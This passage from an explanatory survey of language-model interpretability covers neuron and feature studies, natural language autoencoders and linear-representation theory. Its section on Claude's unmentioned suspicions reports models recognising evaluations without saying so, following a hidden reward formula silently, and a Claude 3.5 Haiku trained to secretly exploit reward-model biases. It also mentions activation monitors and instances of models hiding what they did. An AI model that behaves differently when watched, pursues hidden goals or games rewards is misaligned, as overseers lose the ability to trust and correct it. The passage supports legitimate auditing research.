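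Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. This order depends on how the timing of Concept Energy is defined. The step by which half of the total energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. About 45% of the energy curves had more than one peak, so the loss often continued to act on a concept after probes could detect it.

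Success on a task can come later still. In Pythia-410M, the probe's accuracy at predicting whether a singular or plural verb should follow rose fastest near step 300, but the model's own accuracy on agreement rose fastest near step 1,400. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes such delays partly to the network's last matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token and also has to be learned. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Combining the same activation with the finished model's matrix switched the preference to "are".

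This matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, so task scores from this period may depend on both whether the model has information and how well it can express it. Ge and colleagues found that the features involved in agreement also changed. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Which of these features contributed most to the correct answer changed during training, and removing a few dozen top features was enough to disrupt that answer.

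### Which text caused a feature?

A crosscoder can show that a feature for plural nouns became important between Pythia's checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, but not which sentences in those 3 billion tokens of training text were responsible. The passages that activate the feature most strongly don't settle this, because researchers find them by running the finished crosscoder over a sample of text, and the feature may have formed on different examples. Its timing may also depend on the learning rate or on what the model had already learned, and most of the exact timings come only from the Pythia family.

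To establish a cause, researchers have to change the training, as He and colleagues did for the last matrix. They trained small models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights on the same text, and varied only how fast that matrix learned. Faster learning made the models' outputs reflect the information in their activations sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. To test a feature in a comparable way, researchers could train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with a certain kind of text in its data and one without, and compare when the feature appears in each.

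## Single neurons again, and activations described in words

Researchers used sparse autoencoders and crosscoders to study learned features instead of neurons, because most thought the neurons were too tangled to study directly. In 2026, some researchers returned to single neurons, where Radford and colleagues had found sentiment, and reported that most neurons in recent language models have a role that people can understand. Others trained language models to describe whole activations in English, which avoids choosing a unit such as a neuron or a feature.

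### The poor scores of 2023

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata wrote in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer were similarly hard to interpret.

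A low score can mean that a neuron has no clear role, but it can also mean that the explanation is poor. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the cases that seemed unrelated, the neuron was active because the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

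### What a gated neuron adds

The neurons in most recent models also work differently from those in the original transformer, which apply a simple function to one projection of the residual stream h. A gated neuron multiplies two projections:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It then multiplies a fixed output vector by *a* and adds the result to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first projection acts as a gate, much like those in an LSTM.

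Suppose the gate projection is 2 and the second projection is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. If the second projection is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. If the gate projection is −4 and the second projection is 3, the activation is only about −0.2, and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

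A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two opposite ways, which Cammarata calls its poles. One pole might make "Denver" more likely as the next word and the other less likely, each in response to different text. Someone who mixes the passages that activate each pole could easily conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

### One main job, with offshoots

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and researchers can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so the unexplained group would contain at least 65,000 poles. Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

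The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a rise in the share of interpretable neurons. The 2023 score required an explanation to predict activations, while the new figure is based on how many roles a neuron seems to have. The models, the explaining tools and the treatment of weak activations also differ.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures have a common origin, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These earlier stages show how the neuron came to respond to both fragments of words and advice on home repairs, a combination that might reasonably seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron.

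The essay gives the same kind of reinterpretation for the image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. This explanation is less convincing by itself than the one for "do it yourself", because one can usually find something that two pictures have in common. It would be stronger if the neuron also responded to V shapes that aren't part of cats or cars.

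Cammarata has better evidence from retraining the whole image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the original model's last-layer neurons were interpretable. When Cammarata kept the training data and model size the same but changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

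### Can a description predict a neuron?

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons in a larger set of experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides its MLP layers into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Curt Tigges also led the work on the sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia.

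The researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations each time the model ran. This raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the most positive 3% and most negative 3% of its activations, so it makes sense to focus on those when describing what the neuron does.

A small average increase in loss can still include a large increase on a few tokens. If the loss were 2 bits per token, a 2.9% increase would be 0.058 bits. If all of that increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8 bits, enough to reduce a probability of one half to below 1%. The researchers describe the effects on the model's capabilities as modest.

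Tigges and colleagues next grouped the situations in which a neuron is strongly active according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They call each group a mode. Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. They found that most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, and some neurons were still polysemantic by this standard.

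Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such text is a demanding test of whether a description captures something that activates the neuron, but it can't rule out that other things activate it too.

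The most informative test replaced a neuron's real activations with ones simulated from its description, which restored some of the performance lost by removing the neuron. For strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.100 bits and the best possible restoration undid 0.080 of that, the simulation would undo 0.058. Unlike the test that deleted the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs, this one changed the neuron inside the running model. But the result doesn't show how well the descriptions work for weaker activations.

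### Weak activations and easy comparisons

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the thresholds chosen. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone has to decide whether these weaker responses count as separate functions, and whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

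It is reasonable to discount weak activations if they barely affect the output, which is roughly what the ablation results suggest. But many weak activations can add up, as they did for the Arabic feature in the one-layer transformer, so ignoring them in every case would be a mistake.

Random text is also too easy a test for a description. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado but is described as responding to "places in the western United States". Few random passages mention any such place, so the wrong description would score almost as well as the right one. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would show the difference. Heap and colleagues found a related problem with dictionary features, whose description scores were often as high in random networks as in trained ones.

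Accuracy on a balanced test can also exaggerate how useful a description is on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also flag 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. This isn't an estimate of the study's real performance, since its errors may not be symmetric, but finding the passages that activate a rare neuron reliably requires an error rate much lower than 5%.

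In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that neuron descriptions that work on familiar documents may fail when a model behaves unexpectedly, which is when people need them most. testingthewaters proposes testing the neurons on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and also suggests checking whether a neuron's description helps predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt.

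### Naming neurons and explaining behavior

Even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't explain how the model reaches an answer. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both objections are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job.

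The AI research lab Transluce had already gone beyond labels by looking for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together produce a behavior. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which the lab presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, traces circuits through single neurons. Like Bayazit and colleagues, it estimates effects from gradients. If a neuron's activation is 3, and raising it slightly increases the model's preference for the right answer at a rate of 0.2 per unit, then setting the activation to zero should lower that preference by about 0.6.

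About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. These experiments connect neurons to behavior much more directly than a label does, and they don't require training a dictionary. The paper reports that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders.

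Both tasks have a clear right answer, so it is easy to tell which neurons matter. An open question, such as why a model gave poor advice, has no similarly convenient measure of which neurons matter. MLP neurons are also only part of a transformer. A catalog of them would leave out attention heads, which did most of the character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What would count against superposition?

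Under the superposition hypothesis, a network combines unrelated features because it has run out of neurons. Many combinations should work about equally well, so training the same model from different random weights should produce different, mostly arbitrary ones. In Cammarata's view, neurons grow from a common root, so the things that share a neuron should be related in every copy of the model, even if the details differ.

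Another test is to vary the model's size. Under superposition, a smaller network should put more unrelated features into each neuron. On Cammarata's account, its neurons should instead represent broader categories, as they did in the smaller versions of InceptionV1. Comparing language models of different sizes trained on the same text would be more relevant here, provided the researchers decided in advance which features count as related.

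The two views also differ on how later layers use the neurons. Superposition requires later layers to read a feature from a particular combination of neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they interpreted it as superposition. Cammarata now says nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

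The three Pythia neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" could help decide between superposition and Cammarata's explanation. Each neuron also responded to many other things, but their sum singled out the phrase. If later neurons use the sum to predict what follows, that would be strong evidence for superposition. If they don't, or if each neuron's other triggers are clearly connected to "social security", Cammarata's explanation would be more plausible.

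A neuron that is usually inactive can still respond to many unrelated features. If 20 such features share one neuron and each is present on 0.5% of tokens, independently of the others, the neuron is active only about 10% of the time. Superposition works best when features are rare, so the finding that a model can do without its weakest activations is consistent both with superposition and with each neuron representing a single feature.

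Finding no superposition among a model's neurons wouldn't rule it out elsewhere in the model. An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors couldn't all be at right angles, even if each neuron represented only one feature. Many layers also add their outputs to the same stream. The model could therefore still need superposition to pass information between neurons.

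### From single words to whole explanations

A description of a neuron summarizes what it does across many texts. To learn what a model represents at a particular moment, researchers can try to translate an activation into words. The simplest method, called the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's last matrix, which normally scores the possible next tokens. It works poorly when the earlier layer represents information differently from the last one.

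Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes account of what happens in between. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how a small change in each input number affects each output number. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to turn an activation into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions have very noisy slopes. For example, if a slope is 2 at nine positions and −28 at a tenth, the average is −1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten positions.

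Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. In their preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens. But a list of words can't easily express a relation, such as the idea that a user is testing the model.

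### A round trip through English

Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. In an ordinary autoencoder, the middle is a list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use text instead. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation z. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. Training minimizes the average of

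$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Text is made of separate words, so the verbalizer can't learn that way. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. No person has to say what the activation means.

The researchers measured the autoencoder's quality by the share of variance it explained, a measure similar to R². If guessing the average leaves a squared error of 0.50 and the autoencoder leaves 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

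The two models could meet this goal using a code that people can't read, and some early runs did produce garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalized the verbalizer for departing too far from its earlier way of writing. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

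This start also affects the likely content of the explanations. The researchers had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine which features of a text a language model would use to predict its continuation. When an explanation describes an activation as an expectation about the next words, that may be partly because the verbalizer learned to write that way. Such wording is therefore weak evidence that models represent mainly what they need for prediction.

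### How far can the explanations be trusted?

To check for a hidden code in the explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, reordered their points or translated them into French before reconstruction. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text. The explanations could still be wrong, since a false statement on roughly the right subject could also help the reconstructor.

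The explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. The explanations became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

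These checks work because anyone can compare the explanation with the text, but a statement about what the model is planning can't be checked this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate examination of the method, similarly notes that if an explanation describes a baking recipe as being about dogs, it is probably wrong but can't be ruled out as a description of the model's computation.

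Editing an explanation gives a better test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break suggested the model was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Claude along the difference between them. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were incoherent.

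In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations that said even numbers were rewarded and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". Steering with the difference between the two versions made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't simply insert the desired answer. However, Claude's original behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

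Explanations have also led researchers to discoveries they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the model suspected that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and found such examples in the data.

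### Suspicions that Claude doesn't mention

One important use is to find out whether a model represents its situation as a test, since it might behave better during one. In the blackmail scenario with the engineer who is having an affair, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

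To measure this more widely, the researchers described in words the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and counted the response as aware of being evaluated if any description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned its suspicion in writing. The method also flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations.

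The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if the explanation for any one of 50 tokens mentions an evaluation. If explanations wrongly mentioned one at just one token in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The changes between conditions are more informative. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering Claude toward or away from thinking about tests moved the rate in the expected direction.

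They also gave the method to an AI agent investigating a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal. The model had been trained on invented research about biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, and had learned to exploit those biases secretly. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this goal without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the invented research. That knowledge may help an auditor, but it makes it harder to tell how much of an explanation comes from the activation.

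The method also takes a lot of compute. Improving the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. Each activation's explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe, by contrast, needs only one projection per token.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

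In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at different levels of abstraction, rather than always breaking them into components.

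One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss something important. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes acted against instructions or tried to hide what they did. These investigations often depend on what a model represented at a given moment, which a natural language autoencoder is meant to describe.

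Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe. Neither decision is evidence against Cammarata's view of neurons, because a team can stop seeking a complete explanation for practical reasons even if the parts are easy to understand.

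## Why predicting text produces these representations

The usual explanation for these representations is that text has hidden causes, and a model predicts better if it can infer them. For example, a reviewer's opinion affects which words the reviewer chooses, even though the opinion is not itself a token in the text.

### Working out the cause of a text

Let z be a hidden variable, such as whether a review is positive or negative. If the context tells us about the next token only through z, then

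$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_z p(z\mid\text{context})\;p(\text{next}\mid z)$$

The first factor is the belief about z, the probability of each value given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next token given each value. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory of language models on this formula. The next token also depends on grammar and topic, but z can stand for many variables together.

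Suppose the word "great" has a probability of 0.02 in positive reviews and 0.001 in negative ones. If a model gives a review a 50% chance of being positive, it should give "great" a probability of 0.0105, and its loss is 6.57 bits if the word occurs. If the model gives the review a 95% chance, the probability of "great" rises to 0.01905 and the loss is 5.71 bits, about 0.86 bits lower. The word is rare even in positive reviews, so the average reduction is much smaller. If the reviews given a 95% chance are positive 95% of the time, better prediction of this one word reduces the loss by about 0.004 bits per word of text. Sentiment is useful to track because it changes the probabilities of many words, usually for several sentences.

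The belief itself comes from earlier words. If the words are independent of one another once z is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{pos}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{p(\text{neg}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\log_2\frac{p(\text{pos})}{p(\text{neg})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p(w_i\mid\text{pos})}{p(w_i\mid\text{neg})}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a positive review, and each word adds a fixed amount to it. "Great" is 20 times as likely in positive reviews, so it adds log₂ 20, or about 4.3. If the odds start even, a single "great" raises the belief to 20/21, or about 0.95. If "refund" is ten times as likely in negative reviews, it subtracts about 3.3, leaving a total of 1, which means odds of 2 to 1 and a belief of about 0.67.

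This looks much like the running estimate in the 2017 sentiment cell. An LSTM cell with its forget gate near 1 can add each word's evidence to a total. The tanh also fits, because if a cell holds half the log-odds (in natural logarithms), its tanh is exactly the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". But Radford and colleagues didn't test whether the cell's values follow this rule.

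Words in real reviews aren't independent given the reviewer's opinion. "Great" means something different after "not", and a second "great" is weaker evidence than the first because people repeat themselves. A good predictor has to account for these dependencies. For example, GPT-2 small's later layers reverse the sentiment of "fail" in "never fail".

The tone of a text can also change. If it switches with a probability of 0.1 after each word, a belief of 0.95 in one tone should fall to 0.86 before the next word and keep moving toward 0.5 without new evidence. The best predictor therefore gives recent words more weight. This may be why the network tracked the current tone, and why adding "Wonderful" to the end of a sentence misled the classifier so badly.

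### Why review text yielded sentiment

A hidden variable helps a model predict text only if its value affects how likely different continuations are and the context gives some clue to that value. Product reviews are close to ideal for learning sentiment, because the writer's opinion affects much of the vocabulary and often shows in the first few words. Knowing the writer's opinion would help much less in predicting the text of an encyclopedia.

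The cases mostly fit this account. The encoder trained on books did worse on sentiment than the one trained on reviews, but better on descriptions of everyday scenes. Karvonen's chess model, trained on human games, represented the players' skill. GPT-2 was poor at predicting line breaks, possibly because it had seen little wrapped text.

The amount of text matters too. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that accurate prediction gives nearby output vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The error term in this result is

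$$\sqrt{\epsilon/p_{\min}}$$

where ε is the prediction error and p_min is the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens being compared. If that token is 100 times as rare, the error term is ten times as large, so the theorem says much less about rare words. In a simulation with 16 groups of related words, the distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model never saw the groups. This is the same kind of process that lets word statistics place towns on a rough map.

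But a model could also predict perfectly while encoding information about the text in some complicated pattern across its activations, instead of in a single cell or direction.

### Why a direction?

Part of the answer is in the last step of the model. The final matrix holds a vector g(y) for each token y, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the last activation f(x). Turning the scores into probabilities doesn't change the differences between them, so for any two tokens

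$$\ln\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big)$$

To make "great" more likely relative to "terrible", the model has to move its last activation along the difference between their vectors. Sentiment as a whole has one direction only if the differences for other pairs, such as "love" and "hate", are parallel to this one.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) gives two reasons to expect this. The first applies to contexts that leave a concept open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which doesn't specify the ruler's gender. If the odds of the male word over the female word in each such context are the same for every pair of words, then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" must have the same dot product with that context's vector. The two differences are then parallel, apart from any components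 that have zero dot product with all of these context vectors. This is a strict condition, since the odds of "king" over "queen" in real text needn't match those of "man" over "woman".

The second reason is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. When the context determines the gender, the probability of the wrong word should be close to zero, so training keeps increasing the dot product between the context vector and the difference between the two words' vectors. It does this by adding multiples of the same context vectors to every pair's difference. Suppose all these additions point along (1, 0), and two pairs start with the opposite differences (0, 1) and (0, −1). Once training has added 10 to the first entry of each, they are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is now 0.98, because the starting differences remain but are small compared with what training added.

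The proofs assume that every concept has two values and that each token reveals the value of every concept. Real tokens constantly violate the second assumption. For example, "the" reveals neither gender nor sentiment. The part about gradient descent also considers one concept at a time, in a simplified version of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In Llama-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a passage aligned better with the matching differences between words than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

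Liu, Gong and colleagues ask what the last activation must contain if the model predicts perfectly. Under their assumptions, it is approximately

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\ln p(z=z_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

where the list in brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concept values, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. If this holds, changing the belief about a two-valued concept while leaving the others alone moves the activation along a fixed direction. That would explain why mean differences, probes and steering so often find similar directions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version with separate entries for each concept, which suggests that a dictionary should try to recover log-probabilities.

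Both results require sufficiently varied output vectors, which is a mild condition, and text that leaves little doubt about the concepts. In the 2025 version, the context and the next token together must nearly determine all the concepts, while in the 2026 version the context alone must. For example, the opening "I bought this for my" doesn't determine a review's sentiment, though the full review may. The approximation is therefore least reliable early in a text, where a good estimate of the hidden variable could still save many bits.

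The proof also requires that the tokens it uses differ only slightly in what they reveal about the concepts. If they didn't differ at all, the matrix A would be zero and the formula would give no information about where concepts are stored. It is hard to check whether tokens in real vocabularies differ enough, but not too much.

The 2025 paper tests its theory on 27 concepts in Llama and Pythia models. For each concept, the researchers compared the difference between paired activations with the weights of a classifier trained on the same pairs. The two aligned well for the same concept and poorly for different concepts. This supports the theory only modestly, because a linear classifier's weights tend to follow the average difference between its training groups whether or not the theory is right.

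There is also a limit to what prediction can determine. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows that any invertible matrix G, not just a rotation, can transform the final activations without changing the predictions, as long as the output matrix U is adjusted to match:

$$(UG^{-1})(Gh)=Uh$$

For example, G can leave a sentiment direction at (1, 0) and move a formality direction from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The angle between them changes from 90 to 45 degrees, but the loss stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two versions related by G count as the same, the hypothesis can include the claim that sentiment is linear, but not that it is perpendicular to formality or sits in one neuron. The survey *Beyond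 the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under specific conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none.

These arguments concern the last activation, but most of the representations in the nine cases are in earlier layers. The sentiment direction worked best near the middle of the network on real phrases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in its first layers. Later attention and MLP layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, so they can easily use information stored along directions. This makes linear storage convenient, but it doesn't prove that training will produce it or that one direction will be enough. The character count, for example, follows a rippled curve in six dimensions.

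### Beliefs about the whole future

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a more specific prediction. They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and produce a token at each step. A predictor sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a belief η, a list with the probability of each state. When a token x arrives, the belief becomes

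$$\eta_{\text{new}}=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Each entry of the table T^(x) is the probability of producing x and moving from one given state to another. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. In the sentiment example with a changing tone, the table for "great" is

$$T^{(\text{great})}=\begin{pmatrix}0.018&0.002\\0.0001&0.0009\end{pmatrix}$$

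For a starting belief of (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.00905, 0.00145). Its entries sum to 0.0105, which is the probability of "great". Dividing by this sum gives a belief of 0.86 in "positive". If the tone never changed, the off-diagonal entries would be zero and the update would reduce to adding log-odds.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. After training a small transformer on this process, the researchers fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle,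 so the map alone didn't create the fractal.

A second process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Given the position in this cycle, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. Many beliefs in this process give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). For this process, reading the full set of beliefs required combining all the layers.

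This supports the idea that training on the next token can produce a summary of everything in the earlier tokens that helps predict later ones. In Othello, the board is such a summary. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the hidden states will be the ones people have in mind, because infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same text. A predictor only has to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures. If disappointed and angry customers wrote in exactly the same way, distinguishing them wouldn't improve its predictions.

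The processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process determined the whole artificial language, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text. Shai and colleagues also didn't intervene on the beliefs to test whether the transformer uses them. They expect language to require more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a real model would have to compress its beliefs. A transformer built by hand solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly, so linear storage isn't strictly necessary even in the small cases.

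### Features that don't help with the next token

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, so a model learns to keep information for later only if something in the loss favors doing so. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes three ways a feature can form at a given token in a transformer. The feature can form because it improves the prediction of the very next token, which the paper calls direct learning. It can also form because later tokens attend to it and use it for their own predictions (pre-caching). Finally, all positions share the same weights, so a computation that is useful at one token also runs at others where it isn't needed (circuit sharing).

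"Myopic" training is designed to remove pre-caching, where a model computes information at one token because it will help predict later ones. The model can still use earlier activations to predict later tokens, but the losses on those predictions don't affect how it learns to compute the activations. In one test, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking, at each token, whether the previous one was "A". The mark doesn't help predict the next random token, and myopic models never learned the task.

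The researchers then trained a transformer on Othello and split each weight update into the three parts. They measured how far each part moved the representation of a square toward its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and larger values mean more influence.

| Source of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
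| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning had no detectable effect on squares that don't matter for the next move, but the model still learned about them from the other two sources. Probes read those squares less accurately, especially in deep layers. This helps explain why fine-tuned Othello models failed to distinguish boards with the same legal moves, even though editing experiments had found a usable board representation inside the network.

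In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected how well probes could read parts of speech and other grammatical roles. Simple grammar therefore seems to come mainly from direct learning. Pre-caching had more influence on a feature representing a token's position in the story.

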